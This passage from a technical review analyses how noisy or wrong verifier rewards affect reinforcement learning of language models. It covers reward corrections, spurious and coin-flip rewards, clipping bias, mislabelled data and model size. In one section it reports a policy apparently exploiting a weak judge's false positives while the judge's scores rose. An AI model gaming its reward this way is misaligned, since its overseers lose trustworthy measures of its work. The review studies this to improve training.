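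Gupta and Joshi describe two corrections by Cai and colleagues, who apply them after group normalisation, which could otherwise cancel them. The *backward correction* needs both the false-positive rate, f₊, and the false-negative rate, f₋, and becomes noisy when they add up to nearly 100 per cent. The *forward correction* needs only f₋. This can be enough because subtracting 1 − f₋ from every reward makes right answers average zero and wrong ones average −(1 − f₊ − f₋). The update then has the right direction, and the learning rate can compensate for its unknown size. Cai and colleagues estimate f₋ during training by sending about 10 per cent of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small verifier model. With real verifiers, the corrections added 1.2 to 2.8 points over the rule-based reward.

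Both teams assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the answer is right. El Mansouri and colleagues let the error rates vary by prompt in their theory but use one pair of rates for all prompts in their experiments. They estimate these rates on a fifth of the dataset, using wrong answers made by changing numbers in right ones. A policy's own mistakes may be more persuasive than altered numbers, and they change during training. The assumption fails altogether for wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang tested the forward correction on references taken from a model's own mistakes and found that it did about as well as plain GRPO. Gupta and Joshi add that nobody has tested either team's method on false positives that a policy can learn to trigger.

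### When an error is harmless or helpful

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which reward errors slow learning in a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. If the answers share no features, the score that determines an answer's probability changes at the rate π(y)A(y), the answer's probability times its advantage. An error therefore matters little if the answer is very unlikely. Unless the answer is the best one, an error also matters little if the wrong reward is still below the policy's average reward, because the answer loses probability anyway.

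Wrongly penalising a mediocre answer can help training when that answer is common. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1 per cent, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30 per cent, and the rest have a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the first two answers have advantages of 1.44 and 1.24. Multiplying these by the probabilities gives 0.014 and 0.372, so the mediocre answer's score rises 26 times as fast. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and the best answer becomes too rare to catch up quickly. If the mediocre answer wrongly gets −1, only the best answer has a positive advantage, and the policy learns it without first settling on the mediocre one. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best answer starts out rare enough.

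The result mainly concerns partial credit, because 0-or-1 rewards include no mediocre values. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to give answers that satisfy two constraints. When one constraint was much easier at the start, giving half a point for each could lead the model to learn only the easy one, while rewarding only full success taught both. When the constraints were about equally hard, both reward schemes tended to work. In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the theory doesn't determine in advance which scheme to use.

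The claim that errors on unlikely answers are harmless has limits too. The proof requires the starting probability of these answers to be exponentially smaller for longer training runs, so an error that is harmless in a short run may matter in a long one. The proof also uses plain advantages, whereas GRPO or REINFORCE++ can give a rare answer, once the policy samples it, a far larger advantage than its reward alone would.

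*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that a small change in the reward changes the best achievable value only slightly, but can change the optimal policy completely when several actions tie. If two solutions both earn a reward of 1, any mixture of them is optimal, but if an error adds 0.001 to one, the only optimal policy is to always write that one. Xu proves that rewarding entropy makes the optimal policy change continuously with the reward. With an entropy weight of 0.1, the extra 0.001 shifts an even split to only 50.2 against 49.8 per cent. With a weight of 0.001, the split becomes 73 against 27 per cent.

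This result describes where training would eventually end, but a finite run with such a small difference in reward would normally never get there. When all the answers in a group are correct, group normalisation can remove that protection by scaling the difference up to ordinary size.

### Adding noise on purpose

*ReDit* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately adds independent zero-mean noise to each discrete reward before computing advantages. The noise is typically uniform between −0.05 and 0.05 or Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.029. It is meant to prevent zero gradients when every reward in a group is the same, and sudden jumps when a few rewards change.

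In a group with four right and four wrong answers, GRPO divides by a standard deviation of 0.5, so noise of 0.029 changes each advantage by only about 0.06. In a group of eight wrong answers, the rewards differ only by noise, and GRPO scales that noise up to the size of a normal advantage. The update then makes some wrong answers more likely and others less likely, at random. Wei and colleagues prove that the noise leaves the expected gradient unchanged, but only for rewards without normalisation. In groups whose rewards are equal before noise, the expected update is still zero after normalisation, because the noise has the same distribution for every answer. In mixed groups, the proof no longer applies exactly.

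In the reported results, ReDit raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 from 48.0 to 52.6 per cent on MATH and from 89.1 to 90.8 per cent on grade-school maths. It matched the accuracy of plain GRPO after 9,000 steps in only about 1,000. Adding ReDit to REINFORCE++ improved accuracy on the grade-school problems from 86.3 to 88.0 per cent. ReDit also did better than discarding groups whose rewards were all equal. It made no visible difference with continuous scores from a reward model, which supports the idea that tied rewards are the problem.

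The theory behind it is weaker. Wei and colleagues cite a theorem that learning is slow when a reward varies little between a policy's answers, and argue that noise helps by adding variance. But the theorem is about reward differences that come from the answers themselves. Noise drawn independently for each sample averages to zero, so it doesn't change any answer's expected reward and gives the policy nothing more to learn.

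Two results also fit poorly with the idea that noise helps by providing a training signal in groups whose rewards are all equal. GRPO rescales the noise in those groups to the same scale whatever its original size, yet Wei and colleagues found that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.006 helped less than noise of 0.029. Dr. GRPO doesn't rescale the noise, so those groups get only tiny updates, yet ReDit improved Dr. GRPO by 1.6 points, about as much as it improved GRPO. Adding noise only to groups with equal rewards in one run, and only to groups with mixed rewards in another, would show which produces the gain.

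## Judging how much reward noise a run can bear

Calculations about a single update don't show how much accuracy a whole run loses to wrong rewards, and experiments that measure the loss have produced conflicting results. In 2025, two teams trained Qwen models on heavily corrupted or entirely random rewards and reported most of the gains that correct rewards produce. In 2026, Zhu and Kang found that many of the labels one team had treated as wrong were correct, and concluded that noisy data is destructive. Much of the disagreement arises because these teams use "noise" to mean different things.

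### Large gains from bad rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math with GRPO for 300 steps and changed only the rule for which answers earn a reward of 1. Before training, the model scored 49.4 per cent on MATH-500.

| What earns the reward | Gain on MATH-500, points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
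| Matching that answer, only on problems where it is wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Wrong labels gave more than four fifths of the gain from correct ones. But the result didn't carry over to other model families. Two versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved substantially only with correct labels, and Llama 3 models mostly showed no gain or got worse with the uninformative rewards.

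The difference seems to come from what each model learned before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes Python code in 65 per cent of its answers, although it can't run the code. Those answers are right 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 28.0 per cent for the rest. Training on any of the uninformative rewards raised the share with code to about 90 per cent or more. Shao and colleagues got much of the improvement without training by making the model open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python". This raised its accuracy by 15.0 points, compared with 21 points from training on coin-flip rewards. The same opening lowered the accuracy of the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points. Code isn't the whole explanation, because training on wrong labels worked as well on MATH-500 even when the reward also refused any answer containing Python.

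Some of the gain may also come from recalling test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such unreliable results to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the layers that switch a model from reasoning to memorised answers. However, *Spurious Rewards Paradox* treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include anything the model really learned. Shao and colleagues' AIME results are more useful. On the 2024 competition, coin-flip rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points and correct labels raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, whose questions are newer than the models' knowledge cutoff, correct labels had a clear advantage and every other reward changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A change of 4.5 points is between one and two questions, so the contrast between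 the two years is only suggestive.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 with PPO on 57,000 maths problems and, with a set probability, reversed the correct rewards for all four answers to a problem. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 5 per cent to a peak of 75.85 per cent with no reversals and 72.02 per cent with a 40 per cent chance of reversal. At 50 per cent, where the rewards carry no information, training collapsed.

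The low starting point makes this tolerance look greater than it is. Shao and colleagues measured the same base model at 41.6 per cent with a different prompt, so more than half of the 67-point gain may have come from learning to format answers as the checker requires. Lv and colleagues also tried rewarding 40 stock phrases, such as "first, I need to", without checking the answer. Accuracy rose to 70.21 per cent, then fell as the answers grew past the length limit. Lv and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly draws out reasoning the model already has. That seems right for this model, but it makes reaching 72 per cent with a weak correctness signal poor evidence of robustness, since the model could reach 70 per cent without one.

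Noise did more harm when the rewards were learned. Lv and colleagues trained the same model on open-ended requests with reward models that were 85, 75 and 65 per cent accurate, and GPT-4o compared the resulting models' responses to 200 requests. The model trained with the 85 per cent reward model beat the one trained with the 75 per cent reward model by a net 4 percentage points, which is within the sampling error of up to 7 points. It beat the one trained with the 65 per cent reward model by 25 points. The least accurate reward model's scores also clustered around 0.5, with about a third of the variance of the most accurate one's, so its errors may not be the only reason for the drop.

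### Why coin flips can change a policy

A coin-flip reward doesn't depend on the answer, so its expected REINFORCE gradient is zero, for the same reason that subtracting a baseline doesn't bias the gradient. Something else in GRPO must therefore make random rewards move training in a consistent direction, and the leading candidate is the clipping it takes from PPO.

If a token had a probability of 0.90 when the policy generated the answer and ε is 0.2, its importance ratio can't exceed 1/0.90 = 1.11, so it never reaches the upper limit of 1.2. But if other updates push its probability below 0.72, the ratio falls below the lower limit of 0.8. Clipping then removes the gradient when the advantage is negative and keeps it when the advantage is positive, so coin-flip rewards push the probability back up on average. The same happens to a token that started at 0.10 if its probability falls below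 0.08, but if it rises above 0.12, the ratio passes the upper limit and coin-flip rewards push it down on average. Clipping therefore counters both increases and decreases for rare tokens but only decreases for common ones, so the policy drifts towards what it already tends to write, which for Qwen2.5-Math includes Python code.

This drift needs more than one gradient step per batch, because all the ratios are 1 at the first step. Shao and colleagues tested the explanation in separate runs with clipping switched off and with only one step per batch. In both cases, coin-flip rewards gave no reliable improvement over 650 steps, although results varied a lot between seeds and some runs improved by chance. They first left the exact mechanism to later work, but the revised abstract of *Spurious Rewards* gives clipping bias as the explanation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that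 clipped updates under random rewards mainly change entropy, and warns that a low-entropy policy can still be poor.

According to *Heuristics Considered Harmful* (Oertell et al., 2025), GRPO and PPO can drift under random rewards, while plain REINFORCE need not. Despite its name, REINFORCE++ belongs with GRPO and PPO here, because it uses PPO's clipping and usually takes several steps per batch. Plain REINFORCE can still wander, because individual updates can be nonzero even though they average zero.

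### Wrong labels after a second check

Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong labels that Shao's team had used. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct, either because the problem had several valid answers or because the checker had missed an equivalent form. They then had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem, compared the labels with those lists using a symbolic checker and a language-model judge, and removed 16.4 per cent of the dataset, leaving 12,769 problems. If only 16.4 per cent of the labels had been correct, a random sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels about 1 per cent of the time, so some correct labels may remain. However, a final manual check of 100 examples found no mistakes by the judge.

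They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on the cleaned dataset. The model trained on wrong labels scored 9.0 points lower than the one trained on correct labels on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC. It also scored 1.2 to 5.6 points lower than a model rewarded only for format. Shao's gap between wrong and correct labels on MATH-500 was 5 points, so the hidden correct labels may have added about 4 points, though the two teams' settings differ. The model trained on wrong labels still did slightly better than the base model on single attempts, but up to 6.1 points worse with several attempts at each problem.

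Random labels did more harm, leaving the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model. This is consistent with the coin-flip result, because a coin flip randomises the reward itself and so rewards half of all answers. Zhu and Kang randomised the label instead, drawing a whole number from 1 to 1,000. Answers rarely match such a label, so nearly every reward was zero.

The loss grew gradually with the share of wrong labels, from 1.5 points at 10 per cent to 9.8 points at 100 per cent. Zhu and Kang conclude that no level of noise is safe. The overall trend is stronger evidence for this than the 1.5-point loss, because the difference between two models on 500 problems can have a standard error of about 2 points.

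The damage did not show in the training reward, which averaged 149 per cent higher on wrong labels than on correct ones because the wrong labels were answers the model already tended to give. Entropy was 9 per cent lower, and answers to AIME problems shrank from 1,343 tokens to 932.

Zhu and Kang also tried five modifications of GRPO with 50 per cent of the labels wrong: Dr. GRPO, the forward correction for known error rates, DAPO, SAPO (which adapts the clipping), and truncated importance sampling (which corrects for differences between the generation and training software). None consistently beat plain GRPO, and all scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO trained with correct labels.

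That test is weaker than it looks for the methods that change clipping. The published settings put all 64 prompts of a batch into one gradient step and use each batch once, so the importance ratios stay close to 1 and clipping has almost no effect. The test was a proper one for DAPO's discarding of unanimous groups, but not for its wider clipping range. The same settings would also have removed any drift from clipping that had helped Shao's model.

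Errors in ordinary datasets can do just as much harm. Zhu and Kang checked 600 training examples from BIRD, a public dataset for turning questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them (62 per cent). Across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters, training on the corrected examples gave accuracy 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than training on the originals. Using the forward correction with the measured error rate didn't reliably help. Many of the questions are ambiguous, so part of the gain may come from learning the conventions of the test set, which other people had corrected. But a team that wants its model to write correct queries would want it to learn those conventions too.

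### Errors redrawn at every visit

Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded the fraction of tests that a program passed. Each time a problem came up, they made a new random draw to decide whether to reverse every test result for all 16 answers. The probability of reversal is the noise rate. The scores below average two evaluations near step 250, with 3 to 6 runs per noise rate.

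| Flip rate | Score | Difference from no noise, points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.890 | |
| 10% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
| 20% | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 30% | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

The average loss stays under a point with up to 20 per cent reward noise, but the intervals extend to losses of 3 or 4 points. They also cover only the variation between runs on the same 90 validation problems, so the results could differ on a new set.

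The factor of 1 − 2p for shared flips roughly predicts this pattern of a small loss that suddenly grows. Adam can make up for a smaller average gradient but not for the noise around it. Training needs about 1/(1 − 2p)² times as many answers to average that noise down as far as a clean run does. That is 2.8 times as many at a 20 per cent flip rate, 6 times at 30 and 25 times at 40. The small dataset helped here because each problem was used about 33 times. At a 20 per cent flip rate, almost no problem has its rewards reversed on most of those uses, but at 40 per cent about one in eight does. *Rate or Fate?*, by Rad, Filom and colleagues, models GRPO as a competition between recurring ways of reasoning. By Plesner's account, it too predicts that noise mainly slows learning as long as the rewards stay informative.

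Not all of the improvement came from the test results. An answer without a code block earned −0.25, and Plesner and colleagues never reversed that penalty. At 50 per cent flips, the test results were uninformative on average, but the runs' best scores still averaged 0.599, up from 0.487 before training. This gain was about a quarter of the gain from clean rewards. On a set of graduate-level science questions, 30 per cent flips made no visible difference, but clean training had gained only 6 points there and each setting was run only once.

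Changing which results flip together, while keeping the error rate at 10 per cent, seemed to matter more than doubling the rate of shared flips.

| What flips together, at 10% | Qwen3-8B, final score | GLM4-9B, final score |
|---|---|---|
| No flips | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests for one answer | 0.863 | 0.835 |
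| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Errors that differed between answers lowered scores by about 2 to 5 points, though those rows have only one or two runs per model. Under GRPO, flipping rewards separately for each answer creates false signals in groups where every answer fails, unlike flipping them for the whole group. Lv and colleagues had expected shared flips to do more harm, so they flipped whole questions. They thought that errors on single answers would only slow learning.

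Plesner and colleagues also replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 0.871, against 0.900 with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it reached 0.704 at step 39 and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90 per cent of the programs that really passed, but the 4-billion-parameter judge was wrong about a larger share of the programs it accepted. Each judge was used in only one run and marked a different policy's programs, so the comparison can't show that false positives caused the gap. The pattern does look like a policy learning to exploit its judge's errors, which it can't do when rewards are flipped at random.

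### Reconciling the results

| Experiment | Errors | When a problem returns | Loss against clean rewards, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | 40% of problems reversed | Few or no returns | 4 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 20% of groups reversed | New draw | 0.6 |
| Zhu and Kang | 10% wrong labels | Same error | 1.5 |
| Zhu and Kang | 100% wrong labels | Same error | 9.8 |
| Plesner and colleagues | 4-billion-parameter judge | Depends on the program | 20 |

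Repetition of the same errors probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. In the 150 steps that Lv's team plotted, the model saw at most 19,200 of the 57,000 problems, so it seldom met the same reversed reward twice. In Zhu and Kang's runs, the model went through the dataset three times with the same wrong labels. When all labels were wrong, accuracy peaked around step 200, at the end of the first pass, and then declined. This timing is consistent with repetition causing the decline, but accuracy could also fall in a longer run for other reasons. Replacing each wrong label with a different wrong one on every pass would test whether repetition is the cause.

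The scores over several attempts fit the same explanation. With 40 per cent flips, Plesner's model fell from 0.814 to 0.756 on single attempts but solved as many problems as the clean model when given 16, so it had become less reliable but could still find solutions. Qwen2.5-Math trained on fixed wrong labels scored below its base model over several attempts, as expected if training had made particular wrong answers more likely. The tasks and models differ, and the figures at 40 per cent come from only two runs.

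What the base model already does matters at least as much. If a model needs only to write more code or put its answer in a box, almost any reward that encourages this will raise its score. In Lv's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B's score on MATH-500 fell to zero with 30 per cent of rewards flipped, while the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 withstood 40 per cent. Noise tolerance measured on Qwen models and maths problems is therefore a poor guide to how much noise a model can bear when it has to learn something new.

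It helps to know what kind of errors a verifier makes before estimating how often it makes them. Running the verifier twice on a few hundred of the policy's answers and checking a sample by hand can show this. Training can partly average out errors that change between runs, but wrong marks that stay the same will recur on every pass. The most worrying are wrong acceptances that share a phrase or a format. For errors redrawn for a whole group, a rate of 20 per cent looks tolerable on an easy coding task with an 8-billion-parameter model. None of these experiments shows what rate is tolerable for errors that a policy can learn to cause.

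### A fair noise test for REINFORCE++

The four teams trained with PPO, GRPO or close relatives of GRPO, so their figures don't apply directly to REINFORCE++. Lv's PPO runs come closest to its plain form, because they don't subtract a group mean either. Those runs survived having 40 per cent of rewards flipped, which is mildly encouraging, but PPO's critic can adjust the baseline to each problem's difficulty, while plain REINFORCE++ uses the same batch mean for every problem.

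A fair test would compare both forms of REINFORCE++ with GRPO, using the same starting model, KL penalty, loss averaging and number of gradient steps per batch. The experimenter would tune each method's learning rate on clean rewards and then keep it fixed. Each method would train on clean rewards and on rewards with each of three kinds of error, all at the same rate: flips shared by a group of answers, flips drawn separately for each answer, and wrong labels that stay in the dataset. A weak judge would be a useful fourth source of error, although nobody can set its error rate in advance.

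The arithmetic in the earlier sections leads to several testable predictions. Shared flips should hurt plain REINFORCE++ more than REINFORCE++-baseline, because only the plain form learns from unanimous groups. When nearly every answer in a batch is wrong, separate false positives should hurt both forms more than GRPO, because dividing by the batch's small standard deviation magnifies them. With moderate success rates, REINFORCE++-baseline could do slightly better than GRPO, because flips shrink the gradients of all its prompts equally. Fixed wrong labels should hurt all three methods, because scaling rewards cannot distinguish wrong labels from right ones.

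The test also needs controls for gains unrelated to correctness. Training the same model with random rewards and with rewards for format alone would measure those gains, and a run with one gradient step per batch would show how much of the gain comes from clipping. At least one model should come from outside the Qwen family, and the test problems should be newer than the models.

A comparison between methods should use the drop in each method's score from its own clean run, measured at a step chosen in advance. Comparing two methods therefore takes four averages, one with clean rewards and one with noisy rewards for each method. In Plesner and colleagues' experiments, late scores varied by about 1.5 points between runs at low noise rates. With that much variation, a 2-point difference between the two drops reaches two standard errors only with about nine runs per average, or 36 runs for one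 kind of error. Plesner and colleagues report 64 GPU-hours per run, so 36 runs would take about 2,300 H100 GPU-hours.

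## Checking whether a small model can learn from the reward it gets

If a verifier's error rates stay the same, a larger share of its positive rewards goes to wrong answers when the model succeeds less often. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of wrong ones. A model that solves 2 per cent of its prompts gives 20 right answers and 980 wrong ones in 1,000 attempts. The verifier rewards all 20 right answers and 49 of the wrong ones, so 71 per cent of the positive rewards go to wrong answers. For a model that solves half its prompts, the figure is only 5 per cent.

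### How the success rate affects the signal

Let p be the success rate and f₊ the false-positive rate, with no false negatives. The correlation between reward and correctness is then

√( p(1 − f₊) / (p + (1 − p)f₊) )

In a large group, independent errors also multiply GRPO's expected gradient by this correlation, making it smaller. The errors don't change the overall spread of GRPO's advantages, so a noisy run needs about 1/correlation² times as many answers as a clean run to average out the noise equally well.

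| Success rate | Positive rewards that are wrong | Correlation | Answers needed, relative to clean rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83% | 0.40 | 6.3 |
| 2% | 71% | 0.52 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 31% | 0.81 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.95 | 1.1 |

False negatives, by contrast, lower the correlation more when the model usually succeeds. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the correlation is 0.97 at a 2 per cent success rate and 0.52 at 98 per cent. False positives are therefore the first thing to check when a model mostly fails.

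These figures also change during a run. Plesner and colleagues point out that a judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on the policy as well as the judge. The rewards therefore become more or less reliable as the policy improves or deteriorates.

Learning can still go in the right direction when the correlation is low. In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, the direction depends only on the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. This difference is 0.95 in every row of the table, so a low success rate should mainly slow learning, as long as the policy can't learn to trigger the errors.

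More computing may not make up for errors in the reward. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) describes GRPO runs on grade-school maths with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Noisy rewards lowered accuracy. Generating more answers per prompt brought sharply diminishing returns and did not fully recover the lost accuracy. False negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. The formula gives the same order when a policy solves more than half its prompts. That is plausible on easy problems, but confirming it would require the success rates during training.

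### Choosing prompts the model can solve

The problem comes from a low success rate on the chosen task, so a large model can have it too. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 40.8 per cent on MATH-500 but only 1.5 per cent on SynLogic, a set of synthetic logic puzzles. If 5 per cent of wrong answers were rewarded, about 7 per cent of the model's positive rewards would be wrong on the maths problems and 77 per cent on the puzzles. A much smaller model training on easier problems could get more reliable rewards than Qwen2.5 would on the puzzles.

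A model can have the same average success rate on two datasets but learn from its correct answers on only one. Suppose it always solves two in every 100 prompts and never solves the rest. As before, 71 per cent of positive rewards still go to wrong answers, but a group baseline cancels the rewards for the two solved prompts because all their answers are right. Every update then comes from false positives. If the model instead solves each prompt 2 per cent of the time, some updates come from correct answers.

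It is better to measure a model's success on each prompt separately. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times, choosing equal numbers at each level of difficulty. They did this separately for each model, so a problem could be suitable for one model and not for another.

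This filter needs an accurate verifier. If the verifier accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, a problem that the model can never solve has a 56 per cent chance of getting at least one reward in 16 attempts and passing the filter. Requiring at least three rewards cuts that chance to 4 per cent, but also removes many problems that the model solves occasionally. A second check on the rewarded answers would remove fewer of those problems. Easier prompts don't help a model find its first right answers to hard ones, which is an exploration problem.

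### Whether small models are more fragile

Wu and colleagues cite earlier reports that weaker models tolerate noise poorly, though the weaker models in that evidence weren't necessarily smaller. In PPO experiments by Lv's team, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 withstood more reversed rewards than the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1.

Yi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a clearer contrast between model sizes in *RPO*. They used GRPO on 7,000 maths problems to train two Qwen models that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. With a batch size of 18, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six tests fell 8.6 points, from 43.4 to 34.8. The 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.9 points. Answer lengths collapsed around step 200.

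But the rewards were uncorrupted, and the result depended heavily on the batch size. With a batch size of 576, the smaller model rose to 49.1, averaged over three runs, while the larger one stayed at its starting score. Both settings used four passes through the data, so batches of 18 gave 32 times as many updates, each based on 1/32 as much data. The number or noisiness of these updates probably caused the drop in score. Yi and colleagues' own method, which has the model complete saved partial answers, raised the same small model to 48.8 with a batch size of 18. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was therefore more sensitive to one GRPO configuration, in what appears to be a single run, but this is little evidence of how well it tolerates wrong rewards.

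Wu and colleagues argue that tolerance depends on how well a model fits the task, as measured by its pass@k before training. They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Llama-3.1-8B, which are similar in size. Operation is a set of reasoning questions that use newly defined symbols.

| Model and test | Before | Correct rewards | Random rewards | Format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 40.8 | 71.0 | 57.5 | 55.3 |
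| Llama, MATH-500 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 26.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen, SynLogic | 1.5 | 42.6 | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Llama, SynLogic | 0.8 | 21.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Qwen, Operation | 27.2 | 82.4 | 53.6 | 37.2 |
| Llama, Operation | 60.4 | 76.0 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

Random rewards raised Qwen's MATH-500 score by 16.7 points and lowered Llama's by 5.7, so size can't explain the difference. Leaked test problems can't explain all of the gains either, because random rewards also helped Qwen on the Operation questions. Given the first 80 per cent of each problem's text, Qwen reproduced the rest exactly for 40.2 per cent of MATH-500 problems but for none of the Operation questions.

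The table also shows why a gain from random rewards is a poor measure of noise tolerance. Rewarding format alone gave Qwen 14.5 of the 16.7 points on MATH-500, and gave Llama nearly the whole gain on Operation. Fit doesn't explain every result either. Qwen gained 8.7 points on SynLogic from random rewards, although Wu and colleagues class that combination as a poor fit. Single-attempt accuracy before training would be an even worse guide, because Qwen started at 45.2 per cent on BBH, a broader reasoning test, and random rewards lowered it to 32.7.

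Rahman and colleagues tested partial noise, which is closer to what a real verifier produces. They trained models with GRPO on 2,048 problems and replaced a chosen share of the reference answers with each model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models with as few as 1.5 billion parameters kept their gains on maths and science, which were familiar tasks, when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. The larger 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math got worse on graph problems, an unfamiliar task, when 50 per cent were wrong. The team had filtered the problems to give each model a range of difficulty, so low starting success rates probably don't fully explain the difference.

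A model that still gains from training with wrong labels may gain less than it would with correct ones. At 7 billion parameters, Zhu and Kang measured lower accuracy even with 20 to 30 per cent wrong labels. The noise in Rahman's experiments also differed slightly between models. A model that keeps making the same mistake will match a wrong label more often than one whose mistakes vary, so it gets more false rewards from the same share of wrong labels.

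The best evidence that size isn't the main cause comes from changing a model's training but not its size. The instruction-tuned 3-billion-parameter Llama didn't improve when 70 per cent of the labels were wrong. Rahman and colleagues then took the base version, trained it further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, and fine-tuned it on 43,500 worked solutions with explicit reasoning. After this preparation, reinforcement learning on the same noisy labels produced clear gains. Fine-tuning on the worked solutions without the extra mathematical text wasn't enough. The preparation may have worked partly by raising the success rate on the training problems, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from better reasoning and how much from more reliable rewards.

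### The same noise at different sizes

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of size on noise tolerance within one model family. Plesner and colleagues come closest. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on the same Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With 5 per cent reversals, both models peaked close to their scores without reversals. With 40 per cent, the original runs peaked at 0.804 for the smaller model and 0.769 for the larger one, so the smaller one seemed more robust. Extra runs raised the larger model's average to 0.817 and put it ahead. However, the standard deviation between its runs was 0.035, much larger than the 0.013 gap between the models, and the smaller model had no comparable extra runs.

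The grade-school maths runs at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters also used one model family and the same kinds of noise, but the published summary does not compare the two sizes. Rahman and colleagues used several Qwen sizes, but chose the problems and the wrong labels separately for each model.

To test the effect of size alone, researchers would choose problems so that each model starts with the same distribution of success rates, apply the same rate of reward errors, and tune the learning rate for each size on clean rewards. Several runs per setting would show whether the smaller model loses more accuracy. A second comparison, on identical problems, would measure the smaller model's practical disadvantage, including any that comes from a lower success rate. Without such tests, a small model's failure on noisy rewards is a reason to check its success rate and training settings before blaming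 its size.

### Failures below half a billion parameters

Small models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to what they can learn. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained five models with 70 to 410 million parameters on three kinds of text: simple stories, news and encyclopedia articles. For each of the 15 combinations, they fine-tuned the model on 10,000 examples, trained a reward model, and ran 250 steps of PPO. The reward model learned to score original text higher than text that was cut short, had its sentences shuffled, or came from a different example. The 15 runs took about 16 GPU-hours in total.

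They identified three failures:

- **Frozen adapters.** They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices, called adapters, to a model whose own weights stay fixed. Some software silently marked the adapters as untrainable when the PPO stage began. The policy kept generating text and the trainer kept computing a loss, but no weights changed. Their fix merges the fine-tuned adapter into the model and attaches a new one.
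- **Numerical overflow.** In models below 200 million parameters, importance ratios computed in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, could exceed a million in the first steps. Their fix uses 32-bit numbers throughout PPO.
- **Reward-driven collapse.** Extreme rewards could push the policy into writing incoherent text. Their fix normalises rewards and caps them at three standard deviations, skips small batches whose average importance ratio exceeds 5, and restores the previous weights if any become infinite or undefined.

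Rounding alone doesn't explain the overflow. For a log-probability between −8 and −16, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so rounding two of them changes a single token's ratio by at most about 6 per cent. A ratio of a million requires the two log-probabilities to differ by nearly 14. The errors must have arisen earlier in the calculation or built up over many tokens.

Haque and colleagues tested the fixes only on the 70-million-parameter model with simple stories. When they passed the adapter straight to the trainer, the reward didn't change at all. When they unfroze it by hand, without a reference model, the run crashed in the first small batch. The run finished with all the fixes, but because they added several at once, the test doesn't show which one prevents collapse. Restoring the weights also can't catch a policy that slowly starts writing nonsense while its numbers remain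 finite.

They also propose that PPO is worth trying only if the fine-tuned model has a perplexity below 20. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about each next token, and a value of 20 corresponds to choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. The table gives the perplexity before PPO and the change in reward.

| Model | Stories | News | Encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 51.4; −0.08 | 70.3; −0.19 | 115.1; −0.06 |
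| Pythia-160M | 13.5; +0.24 | 29.4; −0.20 | 53.5; +0.04 |
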